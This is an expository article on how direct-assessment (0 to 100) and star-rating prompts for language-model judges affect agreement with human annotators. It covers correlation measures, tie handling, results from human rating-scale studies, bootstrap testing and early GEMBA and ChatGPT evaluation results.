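# Direct assessment and star-rating prompts for language-model judges, and their agreement with human annotators

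## The two rating requests and how agreement is measured

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to grade a text, usually one written by another model. Researchers test a judge on generated texts that people have already scored, and measure how closely its scores follow the human ones. The wording of the request can change the result. In a direct assessment (DA) prompt, the researcher asks for a score from 0 to 100, and in a star prompt, for one to five stars. Either prompt can also include a reference text, which is a human-written example of a good output for the same input, such as a professional translation of the same sentence.

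In *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a machine-written news summary to grade. (NLG is natural language generation, or machine text production.) The article reports that the sprinter Usain Bolt will run for Jamaica at a relay championship in the Bahamas. The summary gets this right but garbles a later sentence, making Bolt seem to be the general secretary of an athletics body. When the researchers asked for a score from 0 to 100 for consistency, meaning how well the summary's facts match the article's, ChatGPT replied that the summary included most of the main facts but had "some minor inaccuracies and omissions".

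Suppose the score was 80, and the same model gives the summary four stars when given a star prompt. A second summary has the same garbled sentence and also a wrong date. The model might score it 70 but still give it four stars. If human annotators also thought the second summary was worse, the 0 to 100 scale captured a real difference that the star scale missed. If they saw no difference, the ten-point gap is noise, and the star ratings agree better with the annotators.

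### The templates, part by part

Wang and colleagues modeled their two prompts on a pair that Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, had written for grading translations. Their version has blanks for the task and for the aspect, the single quality to grade, so one template serves for summaries, stories or descriptions of data. With the blanks filled in for the fluency of a news summary, the parts are these:

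| Part | DA prompt | Star prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Score the following" news summarization | same |
| Aspect | "with respect to" fluency | same |
| Scale | "on a continuous scale from 0 to 100" | "with one to five stars" |
| Low end | zero means "disfluency" | one star means "disfluency" |
| High end | one hundred means "perfect fluency" | five stars means "perfect fluency" |
| Definition | a note on what fluency measures | same |
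| Source text | the news article | same |
| Reference text (optional) | "Human reference:" and the text | same |
| Generated text | the summary to grade | same |
| Closing cue | "Scores:" | "Stars:" |

The low end of each scale is the opposite of the aspect, and the high end is always "perfect" plus the aspect's name. Neither prompt defines the scores in between, such as 60 or three stars.

The prompt ends with "Scores:" because a language model continues the text it receives, and a number is the most likely continuation. ChatGPT gave a number with a few sentences of explanation, and Wang and colleagues extracted the number with simple rules. Star ratings are harder to extract. Kocmi and Federmann found the same grade written as "2", "two", "two stars" and a pair of asterisks, and some answers were in the language of the translation.

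Wang and colleagues' reference-based prompts differ from their reference-free ones by a single line, which gives the reference text between the source and the output to grade. The instruction above it is the same in both versions and does not mention the reference. Kocmi and Federmann add the line and also change the instruction, telling the judge to score the translation "with respect to the human reference". Any gap between their reference-based and reference-free results therefore combines the effect of the extra information with the effect of the instruction to use it.

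The two studies also differ in how much they label the scale, and this matters more for comparing DA with stars. Both define only the ends of the 0 to 100 range, but Kocmi and Federmann describe every star rating, from "Nonsense/No meaning preserved" for one star to "Some meaning preserved and understandable" for three and "Perfect meaning and grammar" for five. Their star prompt therefore gives the judge more verbal guidance than their DA prompt.

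They also tested two other prompts. The SQM (scalar quality metrics) prompt keeps the continuous range from 0 to 100 but labels four stages along it, starting with "No meaning preserved" and then "Some meaning preserved". The other prompt uses no numbers. The model picks one of five quality classes, such as "Most meaning preserved, minor issues", and the researchers then convert the classes to scores from 0 to 4. Both prompts are useful as controls. Comparing SQM with DA shows roughly how verbal labels affect ratings on a long scale, and comparing the classes with the star ratings shows roughly what stars add to a set of labels.

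### Where the forms come from

The DA prompt copies a procedure for human graders of machine translation. In the 1990s, evaluators for DARPA, the US defense research agency, scored translations from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy, meaning how much of the original's content survives. The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly contest, started with the same scale in 2006. It later had people rank translations against each other, then switched to direct assessment because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of systems, according to *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022). *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Graham et al., 2013) had already explored continuous scales. Direct assessment has been WMT's official method since 2017, according to *Experts,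 Errors, and Context* (2021).

*Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, a later paper by the same team (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues), describes the human task in detail. Each screen shows one translation in black under a reference translation in gray. The worker moves a slider to rate how well they think the black text conveys the meaning of the gray text, and cannot go back to revise a score. The slider has marks at the middle and quarter points but no numbers. It has 100 positions, so the team concedes that it is not strictly continuous. When rating fluency, the worker sees no reference and judges only whether the text is fluent English. The researchers then rescale each worker's scores to the same average and spread, so that harsh and lenient workers count equally. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) describes a version with the ends of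 the slider labeled "Not at all" and "Perfectly". The method is still in use. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) reports about 12,000 such judgments for the English and German language pair.

A DA prompt keeps the human task's range, its two labeled endpoints and the practice of grading one text at a time, but it has no slider. A person drags a handle along a line without seeing a number, while a language model has to write one, so the word "continuous" fits the human task better than the model's. Human raters see the reference translation instead of the source text, so they need to know only one language, whereas the judge sees both. Kocmi and Federmann warn that their prompts' names do not match the human techniques perfectly.

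The star prompt has no such history. Kocmi and Federmann chose it because people often review products and services with stars, and because they thought scoring might be an unnatural task for a language model. They count stars, like the quality classes, as classification. Web training text presumably contains many star reviews. Star prompts are also still in use, and *VoirDire* (2026) includes a judge prompt for "a single star rating from 1 to 5". Researchers are still studying the choice of scale; *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares twelve combinations of prompt and scale.

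Some other papers use "direct assessment" in a much wider sense. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) uses it for any grading of a single output, as opposed to a choice between two, and all the scales in that study have five points. A paper can therefore report results for "direct assessment" without having tried a 0 to 100 scale. "Single-text scoring" is a safer name for the wide sense, and it leaves "DA" for the 0 to 100 request.

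### What changes when stars replace the 0 to 100 scale

Switching from one prompt to the other can change four things at once. The numeric range goes from 0–100 to 1–5. The granularity, or number of possible scores, drops from 101 whole numbers to five. The word "stars" replaces "continuous", and the model may have different associations with each. The wording that describes the ends of the scale may also change, though Wang and colleagues hold it fixed. If agreement with people rises or falls, the comparison alone cannot show which change was responsible.

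The range of a scale can affect agreement with human ratings even when its granularity stays the same. Fujinuma had small models from the Llama and Qwen families grade the coherence of news summaries on five-value scales, shifting the numbers from 0–4 up to 3–7. Qwen2.5-14B's correlation with human ratings was 0.468 on the 1–5 scale and 0.313 on 2–6. Llama 3.1 8B did better on 3–7 (0.426) than on 1–5 (0.309).

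Averaging several ratings increases the granularity of the scores without changing the rating scale. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, point to SummEval, a widely used test set of news summaries in which three annotators rated each summary from 1 to 5. The average of three such ratings can take 13 values. A researcher can also ask a judge for a star rating several times and average the answers, and ten answers on a five-star scale allow 41 different averages.

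### Three correlation measures

Most studies express agreement as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1, where 1 means that the judge's scores rise exactly in step with the human ones and 0 means no relation. Pearson's correlation measures how close the two sets of scores come to a straight line. For judge scores $x_i$ and human scores $y_i$ with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

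Spearman's correlation uses the same formula with each score replaced by its rank, so only the order of the scores matters. If no texts tie, Kendall's correlation is the number of pairs of texts that the judge and the humans put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Versions of Kendall's correlation differ in how they handle ties.

Say people give four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 10, 20, 30 and 100. The judge ranks them in the same order, so Spearman and Kendall are both 1. Pearson is 0.89 because the last score is well above the straight line through the other three. If the judge instead gives 20, 10, 30 and 40, Pearson and Spearman are both 0.8, but Kendall is 0.67 because one of the six pairs, the first two summaries, is in the wrong order. A Kendall figure that is lower than a Spearman figure from another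 paper therefore doesn't necessarily mean a worse judge.

None of the three statistics depends on the units. Multiplying every star rating by 20 leaves them all unchanged, so results from stars and from a 0 to 100 scale can be compared directly. However, they don't detect leniency, because a judge that adds 20 points to every text's score does just as well as one that doesn't. A different statistic, the intraclass correlation, does detect it.

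### Sample, dataset and system level

The researcher also has to decide how to group the scores when correlating them. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries, one by each of 16 systems for each of 100 articles. For sample-level agreement, the researcher correlates the 16 judge scores with the 16 human scores for each article, then averages the 100 correlations. Dataset-level agreement is a single correlation over all 1,600 summaries. For system-level agreement, the researcher averages each system's judge scores and human scores separately over the articles, then correlates the two sets of 16 averages.

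The same scores can give very different figures. Here three systems each summarize two articles, people grade from 1 to 6, and the judge grades from 0 to 100:

| | Article 1, people | Article 1, judge | Article 2, people | Article 2, judge | Average, people | Average, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 60 | 4 | 20 | 2.5 | 40 |
| System B | 2 | 50 | 5 | 70 | 3.5 | 60 |
| System C | 3 | 90 | 6 | 40 | 4.5 | 65 |

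Within each article the judge swaps one neighboring pair, so Spearman's correlation is 0.5 for both articles and therefore 0.5 at the sample level. At the dataset level it is −0.26, because people rated every summary of the second article above every summary of the first, while the judge generally rated the first article's summaries higher. Only the dataset-level calculation reflects this difference, since it pools the summaries from both articles. At the system level the correlation is 1, because the two swaps cancel out in the averages.

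Real graders' agreement with humans also depends on the level at which it is measured. BLEU is an older automatic score that counts overlapping words between a translation and a reference. For translation into English, its correlation with human judgment is above 0.9 across whole systems but below 0.5 on single segments, according to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019). In Wang and colleagues' results on SummEval, DA is slightly ahead at one level and stars at the other.

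Gao and colleagues tested how much the choice of measure matters by ranking 32 automatic graders under 12 measures, which combine the three correlations with four ways of grouping the scores. On SummEval, no two measures produced the same ranking, and changing the grouping altered the ranking more than changing the correlation did. They also increased the granularity of a judge's scores by averaging more and more of its answers on a fixed scale. Agreement with human annotators barely changed under the six measures that use system-level grouping or Kendall's correlation, but rose under the other six. A system-level test that finds no difference between DA and stars is therefore only weak evidence that granularity has no effect.

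The names of the levels vary by field. Gao and colleagues call the sample level "input level". Translation research calls it "group-by-item" and calls the dataset level "no-grouping"; *Ties Matter* (2023) defines these terms, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) still uses them. For whole systems, Kocmi and Federmann report pairwise accuracy instead of a correlation. Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the judge puts in the same order as people do. The judge in the example gets all three pairs right and scores 100%, while random guessing would average 50%. Wang and colleagues report only correlations, at the sample and dataset levels, so the headline figures of the two studies are not directly comparable.

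## What theory and human-rater studies predict about scales

A star rating drops detail that a score from 0 to 100 keeps, and how this affects agreement with human annotators depends on how much of that detail is noise. Statistical theory gives exact answers for some simple cases, and several teams have compared short and long scales in studies with human raters.

### What a coarse scale does to a correlation

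The coarsest useful scale has two categories. A researcher can create one by replacing every judge score with "high" or "low", depending on which side of the median it falls. Psychologists often split measurements this way, and MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues examine the consequences in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*. The loss is easy to calculate if the judge's score $X$ and the human score $Y$ are jointly normal, meaning both follow bell curves and the average of one rises in a straight line with the other.

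Rescale both scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and call their Pearson correlation $\rho$. Then $Y$ equals $\rho X$ plus noise that is unrelated to $X$. Let $S$ be +1 when $X$ is above its median and −1 when it is below. Multiplying $X$ by $S$ removes its sign, so the correlation between $S$ and the human scores is

$$\operatorname{corr}(S,Y) = \rho\,E|X| = \rho\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,\rho$$

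where $E|X|$ is the average size of $X$ without its sign. A correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.40. The proportion lost is the same for an accurate judge and a noisy one.

Five categories lose much less. If the researcher cuts the judge's bell curve into five equal groups numbered from 1 to 5, the cuts fall at −0.84, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.84. The new correlation is $\rho$ times the sum of the curve's heights at the cuts (1.333), divided by the standard deviation of the five numbers (1.414), or 0.94$\rho$. A correlation of 0.50 falls only to 0.47. *Scale Coarseness* reproduces a 1940 table by Peters and Van Voorhis that gives nearly the same factor, 0.943, for five equally spaced categories and 0.970 for seven. If the scores are spread evenly instead of following a bell curve, five categories keep 0.980 of the correlation.

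These factors assume that the judge uses the whole scale. If it gives five stars to nine texts in ten and four stars to the rest, the same calculation gives a factor of 0.58, which is worse than a median split. A 0 to 100 scale does not prevent this, because language-model judges often use only a few of the available numbers.

Bunched scores also make agreement between people harder to measure. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), three trained annotators graded each of 5,364 model answers, mostly on five-point scales. All three gave the same score 81% of the time. But Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, averaged only 0.28, because most of the scores were the same and annotators would often have matched by chance.

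Aguinis, Pierce and Culpepper describe how to correct correlations for coarse scales. In the simplest case, the researcher divides the observed correlation by the correction factor, so 0.47 with five stars becomes 0.50. The result estimates the correlation that the same judgments would have produced on a finer scale. It doesn't predict the correlation from a DA prompt, because the model makes a new judgment, which may differ. A better check is to collect DA scores, round them to five levels and compare them with the star ratings. Any difference between the rounded scores and the stars comes from something other than granularity.

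Rounding can also help if people's scores fall into distinct steps. Suppose a large test set contains equal numbers of texts at five quality levels, which an ideal judge would score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and suppose a real judge's errors are spread evenly between -8 and +8 points. The real judge's Pearson correlation with the human scores is 0.987, but its Kendall's tau-b, a common version of Kendall's correlation, is only 0.894 because the judge separates texts that people rated as equal. Converting the judge's scores to stars, with boundaries at 20, 40, 60 and 80, removes all the errors and raises both correlations to 1. The boundaries have to fall between the levels, because if one fell exactly on a level, an error of a single point could move a text by a whole star.

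If a judge spreads its ratings well across the stars, the star scale should reduce the Pearson correlation with human scores by about 6% when quality varies smoothly, and by less or not at all when human scores take only a few values. A much larger gap between the direct-assessment and star-rating prompts probably has another cause, such as bunched scores or the model's response to the wording.

### Ties and the versions of Kendall's correlation

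Stars produce more ties than a 0 to 100 scale, and the versions of Kendall's correlation treat ties differently. In this example, people and a judge grade six texts:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |
| DA | 40 | 60 | 80 | 75 | 90 | 95 |
| Stars | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Six texts form 15 pairs. The DA scores put 14 pairs in the same order as people do and reverse one, C and D. The star ratings put 13 pairs in the same order as people do and reverse none. They tie C with D, the pair that the DA scores reverse, and E with F, which the DA scores order correctly.

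*Ties Matter* collects the formulas below. In them, $C$ is the number of pairs that the judge and people rank in the same order, and $D$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $T_m$ is the number of pairs that only the judge ties, $T_h$ the number that only people tie, and $T_{hm}$ the number that both tie. $N$ is the total number of pairs.

| Measure | Formula | DA | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
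| Tau-a | $(C-D)/N$ | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Tau-b | $(C-D)/\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}$ | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| WMT 2010 version | $(C-D-T_m)/(C+D+T_m)$ | 0.867 | 0.733 |
| WMT 2013 version | $(C-D)/(C+D)$ | 0.867 | 1.000 |
| WMT 2014 version | $(C-D)/(C+D+T_m)$ | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Pairwise accuracy with ties | $(C+T_{hm})/N$ | 0.933 | 0.867 |

The star-rating prompt scores higher under tau-b and the 2013 version of Kendall's tau, direct assessment scores higher under the 2010 version and pairwise accuracy, and the other two measures show no difference. Spearman's correlation is also higher for star ratings, at 0.971 against 0.943, while the Pearson correlations are almost equal. Every row uses the same scores, so readers can't tell which prompt did better if a paper reports only "Kendall's tau" without naming the version.

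The 2010 version counts each of the judge's ties as an error. The organizers of the WMT translation contest used it from 2010 to 2012 and again from 2017 to 2020, then adopted tau-b for 2021 and 2022. Under the 2010 version, breaking the two ties in the star ratings by coin toss raises the expected result from 0.733 to 0.867, even though a coin toss adds no information about the texts. On real data in *Ties Matter*, randomly breaking a GPT-3.5 judge's ties raised its result on English to German translations from −0.344 to about 0.15.

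Tau-b has a different weakness at the sample level. If a judge gives all 16 summaries of an article four stars, tau-b for that article is zero divided by zero, and Pearson and Spearman are also undefined. Researchers leave such articles out of the average. These may well be the hardest articles, where the summaries are close in quality, so a coarse judge can raise its average by giving every summary of a difficult article the same score.

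*Ties Matter* showed the effect with Metric-X, an automatic grader that gives decimal scores and almost never ties. Sorting its scores into a small number of equal-width groups raised its average tau-b by a wide margin, but the average covered fewer source sentences. The problem also affected a real comparison on English to German. MaTESe, a grader that counts errors and often gives ties, scored 0.281 over 773 source sentences, while Metric-X scored 0.270 over 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X scored higher, at 0.296. A comparison of DA with stars should therefore average both over the same articles and report how many articles dropped out.

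### Pairwise accuracy and tie calibration

*Ties Matter* addresses this by counting how many pairs the judge gets right, including ties. The judge must prefer the text that people prefer, or tie the two texts if people tie them. The last row of the table shows the result as a percentage of pairs, which is never undefined.

On its own, this measure is unfair to judges with fine scales. Expert annotators gave equal scores to 53% of the pairs of English-to-German translations in WMT's 2022 data, mostly because neither translation had any errors. A judge with decimal scores would get nearly all of those pairs wrong, even if its two scores differed by only a thousandth of a point.

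Tie calibration deals with this by treating small score differences as ties. The researcher tries every difference between two of the judge's scores as a threshold, counting pairs that differ by no more than that amount as ties, and keeps the threshold that gives that judge the highest accuracy. In the six-text example, people gave no ties, so the best threshold is zero and DA stays ahead, 0.933 to 0.867.

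A judge's rank can change greatly with the measure of agreement. On the English-to-German data, Kocmi and Federmann's GPT-4 judge ranked first of 18 entries under tau-b, fifteenth under the 2010 version of tau, and sixth under calibrated accuracy.

Calibration is limited because it assumes that a difference of a given size means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Suppose people in the example had given texts C and D the same score of 3. The five-point gap between the DA scores of C and D would then be noise, while the five-point gap between E and F would still reflect a real difference. A threshold of 5 turns both gaps into ties, which corrects the first pair but makes the second wrong, so accuracy stays at 0.933. Calibration also can't rank texts that the judge scored equally, so a star judge keeps all its unwanted ties.

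Calibrated ties may not form a consistent ranking, which matters to anyone who wants to sort texts by quality. If scores within 5 points of each other count as tied, a text that scores 75 ties with one at 70 and one at 80, but those two don't tie with each other.

The threshold also comes from the same human scores that the researcher then uses to measure accuracy. When *Ties Matter* took the threshold from another year's data instead, one grader's accuracy on English to German changed by only about 2%. On Chinese to English, the threshold did not transfer. *Ties Matter* suggests that this may be because people gave tied scores to 23% of pairs in one year and 41% in the other.

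When human raters often tie, a grader can reach fairly high accuracy by calling every pair a tie. A dummy grader that did this scored 0.534 on English to German, while the GPT-4 judge scored 0.573 and the best grader 0.605. A gap of two or three points between DA and star-rating prompts would therefore be a large part of the seven-point range between the dummy and the best grader. *Ties Matter* argues that its accuracy measure is fairer than the older ones but says its authors know of no way to prove it.

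### Experiments with human raters

Psychologists have long debated how many points a rating scale needs. Colman and colleagues trace the preference for seven to a 1924 paper. George Miller's 1956 review strengthened the case by arguing that people can reliably distinguish only about seven categories. *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories* reports a computer simulation in which Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer varied the length of a scale from 2 to 100 points. Agreement between raters rose steadily up to seven points, and longer scales brought no substantial gain.

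Belz and Kow (2011), in *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP*, compared two scales for people grading machine-written text. One scale had seven numbered points, each with a verbal label. The other was an unmarked line with a pointer, which the software converted to a score from 0 to 100. They ran six experiments, two of which were exact repeats with the same raters. In three, 22 university staff rated weather forecasts, and in the other three, eight linguistics students rated descriptions of images. Different people used the two scales.

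The two scales scored the systems similarly. In the first runs, the systems' average scores on the two scales correlated at between 0.94 and 0.96 for every aspect. When the same raters used the line again on the image descriptions, its correlation with the seven-point scale was lower, at 0.82 for adequacy and 0.86 for fluency. Belz and Kow measured agreement between raters with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters rank the texts identically. Neither scale produced consistently higher agreement. W was 0.676 with the line and 0.640 with seven points for the fluency of image descriptions, but 0.480 with the line and 0.533 with seven points for the readability of forecasts.

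Belz and Kow also counted how many pairs of systems each scale separated with statistical significance:

| Texts and aspect | Possible pairs | Seven points | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions, adequacy | 28 | 8 | 7 |
| Image descriptions, fluency | 28 | 14 | 15 |
| Forecasts, clarity | 55 | 24 | 25 |
| Forecasts, readability | 55 | 23 | 26 |

The line comes out ahead in three rows, but never by more than three pairs. Belz and Kow also compared the image ratings with how accurately people in a separate experiment picked out the right image from each description, a measure that doesn't depend on opinion. The correlation was 0.906 for the seven-point scale, and 0.870 and 0.927 for two runs with the line. The raters strongly preferred the line. Belz and Kow conclude that continuous scales are at least as good as discrete ones. Their results support this, but provide little evidence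 that continuous scales are better.

To compare a five-point scale with a slider, Graham and colleagues had paid online workers rate the fluency of 560 translations from WMT 2012. The five points ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the slider had labels only at its ends. Each worker saw batches of 100 sentences with hidden checks, including exact repeats and sentences the researchers had damaged by duplicating words. A careful worker should score a repeat about the same as the original and a damaged sentence lower.

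To compare the scales, the researchers divided the slider into five categories and calculated kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

| | Same worker, repeated text | Different workers |
|---|---|---|
| Five points, all workers | 0.505 | 0.160 |
| Slider, all workers | 0.496 | 0.119 |
| Five points, reliable workers | 0.517 | 0.084 |
| Slider, reliable workers | 0.647 | 0.128 |
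| Slider, reliable workers, rescaled scores | not reported | 0.169 |

The raw slider did slightly worse than the five-point scale. The gains came from removing unreliable workers, which left only 13% of them, and rescaling the remaining workers' scores. Even after both steps, agreement between different workers was barely higher than on the five-point scale without them. It improved more when the researchers divided the slider into two categories, from 0.331 to 0.475. Rescaling alone, with every worker included, raised that figure to 0.510, but the researchers warn against reading too much into agreement on rescaled scores.

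Novikova and colleagues (2018), in *RankME*, found a clearer advantage for continuous scales. They took 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences, and had three online workers rate each output. Some ratings used a six-point scale, and others used magnitude estimation, in which workers score a sentence relative to a reference sentence with a fixed score. A sentence that seems twice as good gets twice the score, so the scale has no upper limit. Their own method, RankME, combines magnitude estimation with a ranking of all the systems' outputs for the same input.

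They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is highest when raters give the same numbers. In one setup workers rated three aspects separately, and in another they rated all three in one task:

| | Six points | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, separate | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality, separate | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness, separate | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
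| Informativeness, in one task | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

The continuous methods did better on naturalness and quality when workers rated each aspect separately, though the six-point scale had the highest figure in the table. The continuous methods also gave workers a reference sentence for comparison, and RankME showed them the competing outputs, so the gain may come from the comparison rather than the finer scale. A DA prompt has neither the open-ended scale nor the competing outputs.

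A larger use of the method shows that fine scales don't guarantee fine distinctions. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge (2018)* reports 4,239 rankings by workers for naturalness and 2,979 for quality. These rankings split the systems into only five groups for each aspect, and the second group for naturalness contained 13 systems that the data could not reliably separate.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) summarize earlier work on human raters, including *RankME*, as showing that fine-grained scales tend to give more consistent ratings. The experiments here support a weaker conclusion, that long scales usually do no harm and can help when researchers also change how they collect or process the ratings.

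### Why a language model may respond differently

Much of the benefit in Graham and colleagues' experiment depends on having many raters, because rescaling removes the differences between harsh and lenient ones. With a single language-model judge, the same rescaling applies to every text and leaves the correlations unchanged.

Human raters and model judges also differ when they repeat a judgment. A person who rates the same sentence twice on a slider rarely stops at the same point. Kocmi and Federmann reran one of their GPT-3.5 judges at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness, and got identical answers, including the same errors. A coarse scale may help human raters by removing small differences in where they stop the slider. A judge like this one has no such variation to remove, though it may still favor 85 over 80 for reasons unrelated to the text.

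The layout of a scale also affects how people use it. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, studied annotators who had all rated the same translations on a 0 to 100 slider with seven tick marks. One annotator used only 13 different scores for 95 translations, nearly all close to a tick mark. Another used five scores, from 83 to 87, while others used more than 40 for the same texts. In earlier years the slider had five tick marks, and annotators who grouped their scores tended to group them around those five. A language model writes its score as text, without tick marks, and its training probably makes some numbers much more likely than others.

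Miller's limit of about seven categories is a claim about human perception and memory, so it is no reason to expect the same limit in a model. The argument for longer scales is also partly about people. Belz and Kow quote a psychologist's 1941 remark that fixed points are a "constant source of vexation" to a careful rater whose judgment falls between them. A model forced to choose between three and four stars may lose information too, but nobody can infer how much from the annoyance of human raters.

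These experiments mostly measure whether people agree with one another or with their own earlier ratings, while a language-model judge needs to agree with people. A judge could give perfectly repeatable scores on either scale and still base them on the wrong features of the text, so a scale that makes human raters more consistent won't necessarily bring a model's scores closer to theirs.

### Testing whether a gap is more than noise

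Suppose DA has a sample-level correlation of 0.45 with human scores and stars have 0.42, on a test set of 100 articles. With another 100 articles, the gap might be larger, or stars might be ahead. A paired bootstrap estimates how much the gap would vary by drawing new test sets from the old one:

1. Draw 100 articles at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it. Some articles appear several times and others not at all.
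2. For every article drawn, keep all its summaries with their human scores, DA scores and star ratings.
3. Calculate the DA correlation and the star correlation on this new set, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat the process several thousand times and sort the differences.
5. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest form a 95% interval for the gap.

If the interval excludes zero, the gap is unlikely to be due to the choice of articles alone. If it includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference, although a real one may still exist.

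The test is paired because both prompts use the same articles in every draw. Articles with summaries of similar quality are hard for either prompt, so the two prompts' correlations tend to rise and fall together. Suppose the correlation for a single article has a standard deviation of 0.25 under each prompt, and the two prompts' values have a correlation of 0.8 across articles. The standard deviation of the difference is then $0.25\sqrt{2-2(0.8)} = 0.158$. With 100 articles, the standard error is 0.016, so the interval around a gap of 0.03 runs from about −0.001 to 0.061 and just includes zero. If the researcher drew separate articles for each prompt, it would run from about −0.04 to 0.10. With 400 articles and pairing, it would run from about 0.015 to 0.045, which excludes zero.

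The researcher should draw whole articles rather than single summaries. The 16 summaries of one article share its difficulties, so treating them as unrelated usually makes the interval for a dataset-level correlation too narrow. If the measure is calibrated accuracy, the researcher also has to refit each prompt's threshold in every draw, because the choice of threshold also varies. An article whose correlation is undefined under one prompt should be excluded for both.

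Novikova and colleagues used a pairwise bootstrap at the 95% level to decide which systems really differed. When used to compare prompts, this method accounts only for chance in which articles are in the test set. It doesn't show whether different annotators, a second run of the judge or slightly different wording would reverse the result. To include the judge's randomness, researchers can run each prompt several times and pick one run at random in each bootstrap repetition. If a system-level comparison is meant to apply to new systems, the bootstrap needs to resample systems as well as articles, and with only 16 systems the interval is often wide.

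A study with four aspects, two levels and three correlations makes 24 comparisons between DA and star-rating prompts. Even if the prompts were equally good, about one of the 24 intervals would exclude zero by chance.

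## The first side-by-side tests of the two prompts

In early 2023, two teams each graded a set of texts with both DA and star prompts. Kocmi and Federmann had GPT models grade translations, and Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT grade summaries, stories and descriptions of data. Both teams ran each prompt with and without a reference text. The strongest model in either study was the original GPT-4, which is far behind current models, so newer judges may behave differently.

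### Translation judges up to GPT-4

Kocmi and Federmann call their method GEMBA (GPT Estimation Metric Based Assessment). The judge grades one segment at a time, usually a sentence, and sees no worked examples. To score a translation system, the researchers average its segment scores. If the model gives an invalid answer, they add randomness and ask again until it gives a valid score. Out of 106,758 translations, ChatGPT gave 1,064 invalid answers to the star prompt and 565 to the DA prompt when it saw a reference. Without a reference, it gave 1,924 to the star prompt and 935 to the DA prompt.

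The translations come from the 2022 WMT contest and cover English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) explains that professional annotators produced the human scores. The annotators marked errors under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A major error deducts 5 points, most minor errors deduct 1, and a segment too garbled to analyze loses 25. Annotators looked for mistakes in the translation rather than measuring how close it came to a reference, so the human scores do not depend on the reference given to a reference-based judge.

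Kocmi and Federmann report pairwise accuracy for whole systems without giving the number of system pairs, but every percentage they report matches a whole number of pairs out of 274. That total fits 13, 14 and 15 systems in the three language pairs, which form 78, 91 and 105 system pairs. Freitag and colleagues list 14, 14 and 15 machine systems, which would form 287 pairs, but no whole number out of 287 rounds to the reported 91.2%. One system was probably left out of the calculation.

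Of the nine models, GPT-2 and Ada gave no usable scores, and Babbage and Curie ranked systems about as well as chance. The other five did much better:

| Model | DA, with reference | Stars, with reference | Stars' lead in pairs | DA, no reference | Stars, no reference | Stars' lead in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci-002 | 85.8% | 88.3% | 7 | 83.9% | 79.6% | −12 |
| ChatGPT | 81.0% | 85.0% | 11 | 82.1% | 83.6% | 4 |
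| Davinci-003 | 88.0% | 85.8% | −6 | 86.1% | 83.2% | −8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 86.5% | 89.4% | 8 | 86.9% | 84.3% | −7 |
| GPT-4 | 89.8% | 91.2% | 4 | 87.6% | 89.1% | 4 |

With a reference, GPT-4 ordered 250 pairs correctly using stars and 246 using DA. Without a reference, it ordered 244 correctly using stars and 240 using DA. Stars had a small lead of four pairs both times. The evidence for stars is strongest if GPT-4 used them to order correctly every pair it got right with DA, plus four more. Even then, if the prompts were equally good, all four disputed pairs would favor the same prompt one time in eight. If the prompts disagreed on twelve pairs and GPT-4 was right with stars on eight of them, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about two times in five.

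The pairs also overlap. Each system in a group of 14 appears in 13 pairs, so one system moving four places can produce the whole gap. Some systems are also nearly impossible to separate. Two of the German systems, Online-B and JDExploreAcademy, averaged 1.04 and 1.05 error points in the human evaluation. Freitag and colleagues mention the same problem with the previous year's contest, where accuracy over so few pairs did not significantly separate the eight automatic graders in the top group.

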